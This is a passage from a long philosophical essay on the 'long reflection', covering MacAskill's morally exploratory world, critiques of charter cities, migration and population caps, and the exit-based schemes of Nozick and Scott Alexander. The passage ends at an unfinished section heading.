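Another commenter pointed out that waiting on Earth may also be dangerous, because if most risks are local, a civilization that stays in one place could be more exposed than one that spreads to other star systems. By Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay, one extra percentage point of existential risk during a ten-thousand-year reflection would do a thousand times as much harm as the delay. The proposal addresses this risk by requiring existential security first, so its case for waiting depends heavily on whether that security is real.

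### Who sets the threshold

Engineers could estimate whether anyone could catch a departing probe, but not how bad it would be if nobody did. People disagree widely about such questions, and a result that one person enters in the calculation as a loss of 200 may be a gain for another. In the same discussion, for example, Hanson said that he would prefer an unconstrained "Age of Em" to an eternal long reflection. The phrase is the title of his book about an economy in which computer emulations of human brains do almost all the work. Some commenters thought that such a world would contain very little of what people now value. Hanson replied that it contains a great deal that he values, probably more than the present world does. He also wasn't very confident that constraints imposed after a long reflection would improve it.

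People would have to settle on a threshold before reflecting, using the values that the reflection is supposed to examine. They might agree that extinction is a terrible loss but disagree about whether replacing biological humans with emulations would be a loss at all.

They would also disagree about what can be reversed. MacAskill has warned that whichever country or company first seizes resources in space may hold them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners often lose their position. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with enormous advantages, yet neither dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, owners who hoard a resource encourage others to invent substitutes, and democracies can break up a firm that grows too powerful, as happened to Standard Oil. If this pattern continues in space, there is little reason to delay first-come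 ownership. But Standard Oil operated under a government strong enough to dismantle it, and a company controlling a distant star system might be beyond any government's reach.

Even an agreed threshold would face opposition from the people it disadvantages. One commenter thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for the next thousand years, everything that could extend life beyond 120. The commenter thought governments might be able to delay technologies that are very expensive to develop and have no clear benefit to the individual. Intergalactic probes fit that description, but a cure for ageing does not, and many voters would demand one whatever threshold the economists had calculated. Later generations, who might have to live under ageless rulers, would have no vote in that decision.

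These are conflicts over whose losses count and who bears the risk, so setting the threshold is a political decision. The wording of the rule matters as well as its strictness. If a treaty banned "practically irreversible change", its enforcers would have wide discretion and could apply the phrase to new technologies, migration or family life. A treaty that banned only interstellar launches and a few other named acts would give them much less discretion, but it would miss dangers that its drafters did not foresee. Each addition to the list would require a new agreement, which a liberal might consider an advantage.

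## MacAskill's morally exploratory world

Ord specifies which acts people should postpone during the long reflection, but says little about how they would learn in the meantime. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill asks how people could build a society whose moral views improve over time and whose members act on those views more often. His answer is a morally exploratory world, a diverse world arranged so that better moral views and better societies tend to win out.

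MacAskill keeps the long reflection as an ideal, though it now lasts "many centuries" instead of ten thousand years, and he still wants it to happen before anyone locks in values or settles other star systems. But he relies less on ten billion people debating and more on many societies that live differently, argue with one another, and gain or lose members.

### How it would work

The scheme has to start with variety, so MacAskill wants more cultural and intellectual diversity. He also wants governments to avoid small lock-ins as well as large ones, which gives them a reason to try out political ideas. His main example is the charter city, a new city whose host country lets it write many of its own laws. Supporters of free markets have done most to promote such cities, but MacAskill thinks they don't have to be based on free markets. He suggests that there could be Marxist, environmentalist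 and anarchist charter cities, and that people could learn from experience which produced the best society.

Other experiments would change how governments make decisions. In *Will MacAskill*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from shortly before the book came out, MacAskill described an assembly of randomly chosen citizens who would speak for future generations. Thirty years later, a panel would judge their work and perhaps set their pensions based on it, and thirty years after that another panel would judge the first one. MacAskill doubted that this would work but hoped some country would try it. He said much the same about Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and let betting markets predict which policies would achieve them, and he wanted to see a city test it.

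Better ideas are then supposed to spread through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion. This requires free speech and norms against lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, with the strictest norms for people in political office. Fairly free migration would help too. MacAskill says that if people leave one society for another, this is at least some evidence that the second is better for them.

He gives no such credit for winning by other means. Having more children, a faster-growing economy or success in conquest does not make a society morally superior. In the interview, he said that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people would now look back on the result as moral progress.

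MacAskill wants to prevent any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer all the others through economic or military domination. A culture that outgrew or conquered its rivals would end the experiment, whatever observers inferred from its success. He says that preventing this could require international norms or laws to stop any single country from becoming too populous, and compares them to antitrust rules.

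An example with invented figures shows why MacAskill does not leave the outcome to unrestricted competition. Suppose two societies start with equal populations. The better one is more persuasive, which adds 0.2 percentage points to its annual growth, while the worse one has more children, which adds 1 point. After three centuries, the worse society would have about 92% of the people. If birth rates were equal, the better one would have about 65%.

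Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked whether a long reflection might make things worse. If values change more or less at random and present values happen to be unusually good, a thousand years of change would probably bring them back towards the average. MacAskill replied that moral change is not simply random, because the best arguments also influence what people believe, though he admitted that this is "a weak force, unfortunately". The case for the morally exploratory world therefore depends on whether good arguments would have enough influence if the stronger forces were restrained.

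### Many societies and one delay

Each society in such a world could decide how to live and how much time to spend on philosophy, without following a common plan, and the others would learn from its successes and failures. But people would still have to enforce the delay in settling the stars and whatever limits they placed on domination.

MacAskill would prefer narrow agreements to a strong world government. He told Patel that a liberal constitution can bind a country in certain ways and still allow many moral views and ways of life. Treaties could do the same for the world if they dealt only with matters such as climate change and new weapons of mass destruction. Patel objected that central powers tend to grow even under constitutions that limit them, as in the United States and the European Union. MacAskill agreed that this might be a worry, depending on how liberal the culture was.

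Hanson worries more about this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of the book, he welcomes more policy and institutional experiments but doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. He also warns that a power able to limit competition between nations could itself lock in the world's values, probably faster than competition would. MacAskill accepts that some lock-in is necessary to prevent worse lock-in, but Hanson complains that MacAskill never considers the risk from the regulations he favours.

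The ban on interstellar settlement could require a lot of policing. The blog Bayesian Investor's review of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) points out that nobody knows how small a self-replicating probe could be. Regulators might therefore have to control anything resembling space travel as strictly as the United States controls nuclear power.

The delay also seems to conflict with MacAskill's other remarks to Patel. He said that if groups with different visions of the good settled different solar systems, they would stay diverse for a very long time, because a settled system would be very hard to conquer. He was more worried that a single power might take control before then, and he put the chance of that happening this century at perhaps 10%. Anyone who shares that worry and cares mainly about diversity has a reason to leave as soon as possible.

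But space settlement would preserve whatever mixture of values the settlers took with them, including the mistakes. A morally exploratory world also works best while its societies are close together, because distance would make it harder for them to learn from one another. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so asking a question and getting an answer would take over eight years, and hardly anyone could move there to see whether life was better.

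### Thinking without growth or rivalry

Larks set out to find what could go wrong if people attempted a long reflection, including if they did it badly. Larks admits that MacAskill does not clearly prohibit economic growth, but considers harsh limits on it a natural interpretation that later generations might choose.

Larks argues that on that interpretation, people would reason worse because practical failures would no longer correct their mistakes. A tribe that becomes too self-destructive can no longer hunt effectively. Groups that understand the world do better in war, and firms that know what people want and how to provide it do better in commerce. Japan shut itself off from most foreign contact for over two centuries, and Larks knows of no great advance that resulted.

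Larks argues that such pressures teach more than physical mastery, because practical work trains people to follow a chain of logic and take new arguments seriously, and these habits are also useful in moral philosophy. Engineers can help without doing any philosophy, because engineering raises the status of careful thought.

Larks also worries about what would replace the old pressures. Ideas can spread because they are fun to believe, because they signal something desirable, or because believers punish doubters. Larks thinks universities have been more vulnerable to such ideas than businesses, since an academic's career depends on the opinion of colleagues, while investors and employers care mostly about results. Without growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, so they would first decide that they deserved a larger share and then construct moral arguments to justify it.

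MacAskill's best reply is that he does not want growth to stop. Reason reports that he rejects "no-growthism" and compares civilization to a climber on a sheer cliff, who will tire and fall if he stops before the summit. He also thinks stagnation may be one of the biggest risk factors for extinction or permanent collapse.

The ban on settling other stars would eventually limit growth, as Larks says, but not for a long time. If energy use rose by 2% a year from today's level, humanity would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,500 years. A five-century reflection would end long before then. A ten-thousand-year reflection would last well past that point, but settling other stars would hardly help. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), MacAskill explained that after ten thousand years of 2% growth, every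 atom within 10,000 light years would have to produce far more than today's whole world economy.

Larks's point about the loss of military rivalry is harder to answer, because some historical evidence supports it. MacAskill likens the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when Chinese philosophers developed many competing views. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that historians also call it the Warring States period, and that Machiavelli's Italy also combined intellectual fertility with constant war. But he does not think pluralism requires war. Max Weber traced pluralism to the division of labour, and Plato to the variety of human passions that flourish in a democracy. Schliesser recommends looking for institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse, and he complains that MacAskill shows little interest in them.

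Japan's isolation is weak evidence against a morally exploratory world, since its rulers forbade their subjects to leave and restricted what they could read. In MacAskill's scheme, a society that silenced its critics could lose them and their ideas to a neighbour. This would put pressure on rulers, much as financial losses put pressure on a badly run firm. Emigration would not stop an attractive falsehood from spreading through every society at once. Larks notes that a ban on lying would not stop it either, because people can avoid unwelcome conclusions without lying, for instance by re-running an analysis until it gives the result they expected.

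If moral progress proved impossible, Larks would rather have material progress. MacAskill's morally exploratory world could allow both for several centuries, as long as the enforcing body limited itself to preventing conquest and interstellar launches.

### Migration as moral evidence

Larks agrees that migration reveals what people prefer, and more credibly than surveys do. The chance to flee to the hills once limited how badly empires could treat their subjects, and communist governments had to keep their people in at gunpoint.

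However, a society could attract migrants by living off other societies. Larks imagines one society with many children and another with none, where people are very slightly happier. Suppose, using invented figures, that each has 10 million adults. In the first, which we can call Nursery, each couple raises four children, half of whom move away as adults. In the second, Haven, nobody has children.

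| In each generation | Nursery | Haven |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10 million | 10 million |
| Children raised | 20 million | 0 |
| Net migration | 10 million leave | 10 million arrive |
| Adults in the next generation | 10 million | 10 million |
| Adults in the next generation without migration | 20 million | 0 |

Anyone who judged the societies by net migration would rank Haven first in every generation, though it would be empty within a lifetime if people stopped arriving. Haven might also be happier only because it avoids the cost of raising children. If raising a child costs $200,000, each adult in Nursery spends $400,000 and each adult in Haven spends nothing. Yet half of the children will work and pay taxes in Haven.

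One remedy would be for Haven to pay Nursery $200,000 for each arrival. Adults in both societies would then bear a net cost of $200,000. If people kept moving to Haven, their moves would be better evidence that they preferred its way of life. But somebody would have to calculate and collect the payment, and a society might also live off others by begging, extortion or pollution, each of which would need its own correction.

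But dependence on migrants does not prove that a society is a parasite. For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, London recorded more burials than baptisms and grew only because people came from elsewhere. In return, it gave the rest of England trade, government and books. A monastery has no children, yet few people would call it worthless for that reason. MacAskill can accept Larks's example because he calls migration only some evidence, and an observer who knew the birth rates would interpret the migration figures differently.

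The evidence also calls for caution because people often move to wherever wages are higher. Counting migration therefore indirectly rewards economic growth, even though MacAskill says that faster growth does not show moral superiority. Migration also provides little evidence of how a society treats those who cannot leave. Free Europeans, for example, moved to slave colonies to make their fortunes. MacAskill regards factory farming as a moral atrocity, but farm animals cannot emigrate, and cheap meat may attract people to a country. Migration is therefore better evidence of what suits the people who move than of justice, and people would have to rely mostly on argument to identify the worst moral errors.

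### Population caps and antitrust

A limit on population would interfere with the migration that people are supposed to learn from. Larks thinks it is not entirely implausible that the United States and its close allies could conquer the rest of the world today. If a long reflection began tomorrow, the United States might therefore have to stop all immigration immediately and perhaps deport people. Nobody could move there, however attractive it was, so migration would no longer show what people wanted.

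Larks adds that a cap could cause something like a bank run, in which everyone who might someday want to move rushes in before the places run out. If a population grew through births, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the cap without atrocities.

A country's population is a poor measure of the danger it poses to others. A population cap would affect India and China, which each have more than 17% of the world's people, before the United States, which has about 4%. A cap low enough to restrain the United States would require India and China to lose about three-quarters of their populations.

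MacAskill says only that preventing domination could require such limits, so he could drop them without giving up the rest of the scheme. A treaty could instead limit long-range weapons and armies, which would restrain powerful countries more directly and leave people free to move. Alternatively, a country that grew too large could split into independent states and each could still accept migrants, though this would achieve little if the new states remained close allies.

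Larks also rejects the comparison with antitrust law. In the United States and the European Union, a firm may become a monopoly by having better technology or being more efficient. The law forbids certain unfair methods of gaining a monopoly and some kinds of conduct by firms that have one. By analogy, Larks argues, countries should be free to gain people through immigration or births, but not through slavery.

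Larks describes monopoly law correctly, but competition authorities can also block a merger because of the power the combined firm would have, even if neither firm has done anything wrong. The analogy could therefore support a rule against annexations and unions that would create a dominant country. A better defence of MacAskill would drop the analogy. A government can still intervene after a firm becomes a monopoly, but nobody could restrain a country that had become stronger than all the others combined. This is a reason to act earlier against countries than against firms, although it does not show that population is the right thing to limit.

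The rule that Larks derives from antitrust law is the more liberal one, because it forbids wrongs such as conquest but allows other kinds of growth. Its weakness is that a country could become dominant by fair means and then start to use force.

Larks would prefer reflection to take place alongside economic growth and intergalactic settlement rather than before them. This is also a decentralized version of the long reflection, and in one respect it is more radical than MacAskill's, because nobody would have to stop spaceships from leaving. People in many places would keep arguing while they built, traded and settled, and anyone who disliked the result could move farther out. But those most eager to expand would claim the most territory, whatever their values, and their choices would be the hardest to reverse. Larks relies on competition to keep people in touch with reality, while MacAskill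 fears that it would reward qualities that have nothing to do with morality.

### How security changes values

In a comment on Larks's post, Lukas Gloor raised a different concern, that any period set aside for reflection changes the conditions in which people form their values, and that somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable. He thinks discussions of the long reflection have overlooked one such change, a "lack of morally urgent causes".

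A kind of desperation about the state of the world drives many highly dedicated altruists. During a long reflection, people would supposedly have solved the most serious problems or put them on hold, so fewer of them would build their identity around a cause. They might therefore reach different conclusions about what matters than people who grew up among emergencies. Gloor thinks anyone planning a reflection should know this, but doesn't regard it as good or bad in itself.

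MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery, which he traces to Quakers such as Benjamin Lay. Lay campaigned against the slaveholders around him and was not taking part in a calm inquiry into the good life.

A morally exploratory world would be less exposed to this problem than ten billion people debating in comfort. Even if it were safe from extinction, a world with many kinds of society would almost certainly contain some whose injustices outraged their neighbours, so reformers would still have causes. But those causes would exist only because people were suffering under bad arrangements, so a defender of the scheme could not comfortably count them as an advantage.

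### Doubts about charter cities

Reason's reviewer saw the proposal as liberalism under another name. MacAskill compares political experiments with John Stuart Mill's argument that liberty lets the best ideas win through competition, and he expects people to "vote with their feet" by leaving unattractive societies. The reviewer also liked that MacAskill does not require everyone to agree in the end. MacAskill thinks even a world of people who wanted only what was best for themselves could turn out very well.

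Matt Johnson's review in Quillette, *The Problems with Longtermism*, calls the plan for charter cities quixotic and probably counterproductive. He argues that a city's culture grows from the bottom up and that social engineers can't treat a city as a blank sheet. He doubts that a democratic public would choose such a variety of systems when successful ones already exist, and asks whether anyone would vote to live under anarchist communitarianism. He says political scientists can instead study existing countries and the historical record, which he thinks shows that Marxism does not need another trial.

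The objection about voting applies if a government imposes the experiment on an existing city, but a new city that admits only volunteers needs no majority. Early in the twentieth century, Jewish settlers in Palestine founded the first kibbutzim, where members held property in common. They did not need most people elsewhere to approve. But the founders' children did not volunteer, so it matters a great deal whether people can leave in practice.

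Johnson also disputes MacAskill's example of a success, Shenzhen. In 1979, Deng Xiaoping's government created a special economic zone there with freer markets than the rest of China, and the zone's average yearly income grew two-hundredfold in forty years, or about 14% a year. Johnson attributes this to market reforms that had already worked in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Cato Unbound's *Local Governments Are Changing the World* (2018) notes that new jurisdictions can import institutions that have succeeded elsewhere or try new ones. On Johnson's account, Shenzhen imported proven institutions, whereas a morally exploratory world mostly needs jurisdictions that try new ones.

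Even some supporters doubt that competition between jurisdictions produced the well-known successes. Cato Unbound's *Why Charter Cities?* (2018) attributes Hong Kong's rise to the accident of British rule and to particular administrators, Singapore's largely to Lee Kuan Yew, and Shenzhen's to businessmen from Hong Kong looking for places to invest.

Shenzhen is an awkward example for MacAskill. Its success is largely economic, and by his own standard economic growth does not show that a society is morally better. The blog post *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) observes that Shenzhen is the only political experiment he mentions approvingly, and that he passes over the massacre at Tiananmen Square. People cannot freely say what they think of an experiment's results under a government that crushes protest, even if that government can test policies such as tariffs well.

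Private cities have a similar weakness. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The new authoritarian metropolises* traces the idea to economist Paul Romer, who meant charter cities to help poor countries develop, and says venture capitalists have since turned it into a plan for privately run cities. Their promoters talk about freedom but would leave government to corporate boards instead of voters. The article still argues that cities are worth using for political experiments, provided they serve democracy.

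### Experiments on people

Philosophers have examined more directly whether people can learn about morality by trying things. *Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni, 2023) defines a moral experiment as an action that tests a moral belief. For example, if you normally lie to a friend about an ugly dress, you might tell the truth once to see whether it seems wrong. Even if you predicted the friend's reaction perfectly, you could still change your mind about honesty.

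Popper and Hänni think that real cases can teach people things that imaginary ones cannot. In one study they cite, subjects believed they could give an electric shock to one mouse or let five others receive it. Compared with people who only imagined a similar choice, they were more likely to shock the one mouse. Such studies are small, but they suggest that a civilization that only debated would miss part of the evidence. This supports MacAskill's move from debate to experiments.

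Such experiments are riskier than Mill's "experiments in living", which mostly affect the people who choose them. An experiment can teach us much about whether an act is wrong only if there is a reasonable chance that it is wrong, in which case someone may suffer. Popper and Hänni accept this risk because the knowledge benefits everyone. They regard moral experiments as a public good, which people will supply too rarely unless society subsidizes them. Suppose an experiment lowers one city's welfare by 10 units and raises that of fifty others by 1 unit each. The world gains 40 units overall, but the city has no selfish reason to run the experiment. Popper and Hänni would also punish moral pioneers relatively lightly for large mistakes, though this policy may appeal less to residents of a city where an experiment failed.

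In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons defend political experiments that many liberals would reject. They begin with John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Rawls concluded that such people would insist on democracy. Porter and Gibbons reply that they would also want to avoid existential catastrophe, and that voters are often ignorant, irrational and focused on the short term. They argue that since nobody knows which system would reduce the danger most, people have some reason to permit experiments with at least some non-democratic systems. They do not claim that this reason outweighs every argument for democracy.

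Experiments could not directly show which political system best handles an existential catastrophe, because nobody can wait for one to find out. Porter and Gibbons instead propose looking at how well each system promotes informed, long-term decisions in general. MacAskill told Tyler Cowen, the host of Conversations with Tyler, that the record of democracy and liberalism, among other things, over the past two centuries justifies promoting them further. He could still allow a few cities to try something else, but that record gives him a reason to keep those cities few and small.

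*Moral Teleology* is more optimistic about the process as a whole. It argues that the right mechanisms and institutions together put pressure on societies to improve morally. If so, MacAskill's weak force could become stronger over time. The difficulty is identifying the right institutions in advance without assuming the moral conclusions they are supposed to help people discover.

Some people do not want to explore morality. The Bayesian Investor review suggests the Amish as a rough model of a decentralized long reflection, since they adopt new technology cautiously and have hardly any central government, though their approach makes progress much slower. But the Amish are not looking for a better morality, because they believe they already have one. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) argues that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement,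 which means also tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views. MacAskill hopes that open-minded and exploratory values will guide the future, but a liberal world would also have to leave room for communities that regard those values as a mistake, even if they contribute nothing to the search for a better morality.

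## Many communities with a right to leave: Nozick and the Archipelago

Communities with no interest in moral exploration could still belong to a world whose only common commitment is that people may choose where to live. The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a world as a "meta-utopia" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and the blogger Scott Alexander described one as the "Archipelago" in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. In a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill says that readers could interpret both ideas as proposals for viatopia, his term for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. The essay treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

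Neither Nozick nor Alexander wrote to defend the long reflection. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick had already argued that only a minimal state is legitimate, and wanted to show that it could also be inspiring. Such a state does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. Alexander was looking for a way to end quarrels over culture.

Nozick's and Alexander's schemes are still useful to a defender because they describe in some detail what we can call distributed reflection, in which many communities work out how to live, each in its own way, with no common plan or timetable. Both schemes depend on a right of exit, the freedom of any person to leave one community for another. Little else of this kind exists. Aldred (2024) included Alexander's essay in *Long Reflection Reading List* after finding no real discussion of whether to divide the future among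 people or combine their preferences.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

The best possible world for one person would not be the best for another, so Nozick asks in what sense any world could be best for everybody. He tells each reader to imagine a world to live in and people to share it with. Those people have the same right, so they can stay or imagine worlds of their own and move there. Nozick calls a world an association if all its inhabitants may leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some of them may not.

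If this process ever ended, it would leave only stable associations, whose members cannot imagine another lasting association they would rather join. No absolute monarch could exploit the other members of a stable association, because they would all prefer the same world without the monarch. More generally, no group of members could be better off on their own, or they would secede.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl together produce 12 units of whatever they value, and Ann and Ben could produce 9 without Carl. If each took 4, Ann and Ben would have only 8 between them and would leave. Carl can therefore get at most 3, which is what his presence adds. Nozick argues that Carl would not have to accept less, since other associations would compete for him as firms compete for workers. The members of a stable association would then each receive what they contribute, unless they all agreed to share on some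 other principle.

Nozick offers no formal proof and admits he has not shown that stable associations exist. If a community of n people produced n² units and shared them equally, each member would receive n, and everyone would always want to move to a larger community.

In his thought experiment, Nozick also forbids people to imagine a world's inhabitants in a way they know will make those inhabitants want to stay. Otherwise, someone could imagine a world of slaves who want nothing more than to be slaves there, and none of them would ever leave. But real parents shape what their children want, and Nozick's rule can't prevent that.

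The real world differs from the model in other ways too. People cannot invent companions who share their ideals. Communities can invade one another. Finding out about other places and moving to them takes money and effort, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick calls the closest real arrangement to the model "the framework", a society with many kinds of community. People can join a community if its members accept them, and they can reshape it or leave.

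### Designing a society or filtering many

One of Nozick's arguments for the framework bears directly on the long reflection. He supposes, contrary to his own opinion, that one kind of society is best for everyone. People could look for it with a design device, which means deciding what the best society is and then building it. Nozick imagines cavemen meeting to work out the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. The alternative is a filter device, which starts with many options and eliminates the bad ones. This generally takes less knowledge, since people can often recognise what is wrong with a society without being able to describe a perfect one.

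In the framework, people filter communities by deciding whether to stay. They try out communities, abandon or change the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. As communities improve, people become harder to satisfy and have better ideas for new ones. They can also return to an idea that failed earlier if conditions have changed, whereas evolution cannot easily bring back a lost mutation.

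In 2018, MacAskill pictured ten billion people debating before anyone builds. This is close to what Nozick calls a design device, so Nozick's argument counts against it and in favour of MacAskill's later, more experimental version. But Nozick's alternative, filtering, is no use for an act that might kill everyone.

Although Nozick was a libertarian, communities within the framework could ban books, regulate sex or hold all property in common. A kibbutz could refuse to let a member opt out of equal sharing, though Nozick thought a nation may not impose it on its citizens. He would exclude only "imperialistic" utopians, who want to force everyone into one pattern of life. "Missionary" utopians, who hope to persuade everyone but will not force them, could support the framework. Ord, who hopes for a final answer, could also support the framework as long as nobody had to accept that answer.

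The framework still needs a central authority to stop communities from seizing one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick expects people to keep improving the details, but he insists the framework must always remain voluntary. That requirement is a deliberate lock-in, much like Ord's idea of locking in only the principle of minimising lock-in. Individuals could still bind themselves, and Nozick believes a free system would even let a man sell himself into slavery. If everyone signed away their freedom, the framework would start working again when the next generation grew up, though this assumes the children would know they had a choice.

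### What the Archipelago leaves to its government

Alexander starts from a problem within liberalism. If a government may stop only direct harms such as violence and theft, it can do nothing about an advertisement that leads more people to smoke. If it may also stop indirect harms to the culture, religious conservatives and their opponents will each try to ban what the other side does. His solution is to let whole communities differ. He imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Colonies usually have a charter that states their ideals and form of government, and admit only people who agree with the charter. The government could be a direct democracy or an absolute monarchy.

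The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov. All the communities pay for its army, which stops them from invading each other and is also used against communities that threaten others through pollution, for example by warming the climate. Each community decides how much outside information it wants, and nobody may force more on it.

UniGov's most important work concerns children. A conservative Christian couple might have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she wanted to leave, she could get a free ticket from a UniGov embassy, and UniGov would destroy any community that tried to keep her. An abused child may not know that escape is possible, so UniGov also enforces laws on child-rearing and sends every child a teacher, who describes the other communities and explains how to leave. The capital accepts anyone. UniGov may also charge extra taxes to people who have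 one community educate their children at great expense and then move away to avoid paying for other children's education.

UniGov has more power than Alexander suggests. He says that, apart from its rules on children and taxes, it does very little beyond preventing force. But it decides how much pollution is too much, what every child must hear about the world, and who has moved for a bad reason.

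### Three communities under both schemes

Suppose the world contains three communities. Commons shares all its income equally. Cloister has withdrawn from what it considers a corrupt world, and hides from its children that other communities exist. Foundry, a community of engineers, wants to do two things that nobody could reverse: release a fast-growing alga into the ocean as a source of fuel, and send self-replicating probes to other stars.

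| Act | Nozick's framework | The Archipelago |
|---|---|---|
| Commons refuses to let members keep private incomes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cloister's adults ban foreign books and broadcasts | Allowed | Allowed, and UniGov stops outsiders from broadcasting to them |
| Cloister hides the alternatives from its children | Forbidden, but the means of enforcement are unsettled | Forbidden, and UniGov sends a teacher |
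| Foundry releases the alga | Depends on the risk and on compensation | Forbidden if UniGov considers it a threat to the others |
| Foundry launches the probes | Apparently allowed | Apparently allowed |

Unlike its adults, Cloister's children did not choose isolation. Nozick says that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives, but that parents may think it important to keep them from hearing about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He leaves this conflict unresolved. Alexander's teacher gives defenders of distributed reflection a better answer, because children cannot use a right of exit they have never heard of. But Cloister may regard any lesson about the outside world as propaganda, whoever writes it. UniGov could reduce the conflict by teaching only what a visitor could check, such as where the other communities are and how their members live.

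The alga puts people in every community at risk. Suppose it would earn Foundry $150 million but had a 1% chance of ruining the world's fisheries, which would cost the other two communities $10 billion. Nozick lists three ways to treat an act that might harm others: prohibit it, allow it if the actor compensates those who suffer harm, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Foundry could not pay $10 billion afterwards, but it could pay the expected loss of $100 million in advance and still make a profit of $50 million.

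Nozick points out that people who receive such payments can pool them to compensate the actual victims. This works when each accident harms only a few people. If the alga ruined the fisheries, everyone in Commons and Cloister would suffer at once, and the pool would cover only a hundredth of their losses. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate. Of the three policies, only prohibition protects people from a disaster they would all share. Nozick accepts that people may prohibit some risky acts, but he finds it hard to imagine a principled way to decide, within a theory of natural rights, which risks are too great. Alexander does not say how likely a harm must be before UniGov sends the army.

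The right of exit doesn't help here, because people in all three communities depend on the same ocean. They need a common rule about such acts, even if they agree on nothing else.

The probes are harder to prohibit because they would go to uninhabited places, trespass on nobody's property, and may have no victims. Elsewhere in his book, Nozick forbids people to take unowned things if this makes others worse off, unless they compensate those people. That could make the launch more expensive without delaying it. In the Archipelago, UniGov provides ships for people who want to settle uninhabited lands. Taken literally, both schemes permit the act that defenders of the long reflection most want to postpone. To prohibit it, the defenders would have to add a rule that binds all three communities.

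An authority strong enough to enforce such a rule could also abuse its power. Nozick says he has nothing special to add to the literature on controlling such an authority. In a note, he quotes a dilemma from a 1955 volume on federalism edited by Arthur MacMahon. If a federal government may use force to make its member states do their duty, no constitution can reliably stop it from turning the federation into a centralised state. Without that power, it cannot stop determined states from going their own way. Alexander avoids the problem by imagining a wizard who does not want to rule and citizens who are fiercely proud of the Archipelago.

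Some common rules can limit a total without telling any particular person what to do. In another note, Nozick imagines a "genetic supermarket" where parents choose their children's traits and nobody decides centrally what future people will be like. If a government wanted equal numbers of boys and girls, it could require clinics to pair each couple who wanted a boy with a couple who wanted a girl. Couples who wanted the more popular sex would then pay others to choose the less popular one. A similar market could preserve unaltered human genes, which Ord's rule can protect only by interfering with parents. If people agreed that a tenth of families should be left unaltered, they could pay volunteers to remain so. Somebody would still have to set the share, but officials would not have to choose the families.

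### The cost of leaving

A right to leave protects people less the more they would lose by leaving. Suppose that a woman would lose work, property and friendships worth $100,000 to her if she moved, and that she expects to live in her new home for twenty years. She will move only if life there is better by more than $5,000 a year. Her present community can therefore keep her while treating her up to $5,000 a year worse than its rivals would. A $2,000 ticket from UniGov would lower that figure only to $4,900.

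Alexander himself doubts that people use exit rights much. Americans can easily move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons. He asks, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" But he also mentions the many Jews who left Eastern Europe for America and the many black Americans who left the South. These examples fit the calculation, since people will accept great hardship to escape severe oppression but not to escape a slightly worse government.

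Nozick recognises that telling people to leave a community is less reasonable than telling them not to join, especially if it has changed since they joined. He suggests that new members sign a contract requiring the community to compensate them if it later departs from an agreed structure, and they could use the money to move. This would work well for the founders of Commons, but their children would grow up there without having signed a contract.

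Debts can make leaving harder still. A community might pay for a doctor's training on the explicit agreement that she will practise at home, and Nozick agrees that she may then owe it something. But if a community could set such debts at any level, it could keep its members from leaving without physically stopping them, so the central authority would have to limit the debts.

A person who leaves also needs somewhere to go. Nozick lets communities refuse newcomers, so someone could have a right to leave but no community that would take them. Alexander's open capital solves this problem, though it might become crowded if many communities refused newcomers. His more practical proposal is for people to form subcultures, increasingly over the internet, which they can join or leave without moving house. However, these subcultures cannot protect their members from the laws of the country where they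 live.

### Whether people choose better communities

MacAskill hopes that individual choice would lead the best societies to win out. Nozick's filter instead preserves the communities that their members want to live in. He admits that in his model all the inhabitants of a world might agree on an atrocious principle. If everyone in Commons enjoyed a way of life that ruined the soil for their great-grandchildren, none of them would have a reason to leave, and the people who suffered would not yet exist. The central authority would step in only if the damage spread to another community. As with migration in a morally exploratory world, a community's popularity is mainly evidence of how it treats people who can choose.

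MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, also argue that a near-best future is very unlikely by default, and that people will have to try really hard to bring one about. Nozick's system allows experiments but doesn't require them, so people are free to stagnate. He mentions that a government might get more innovation by taxing people who do not experiment, but his own system does not do this.

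Nozick could reply that people who care about morality would be free to found communities, set an example and try to persuade the rest. He also thinks very different kinds of life may tie as best for the same person, in which case no single community would be the right one for everybody. And he believes people have a right to live as they like whether or not they choose well. This last reply would satisfy a liberal who values the framework for its own sake, but not MacAskill. If a thousand years of free choice produced communities that were pleasant but morally no wiser than today's, Nozick would have no complaint, while MacAskill would think humanity had wasted the opportunity.

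### Whether separate communities learn from each other

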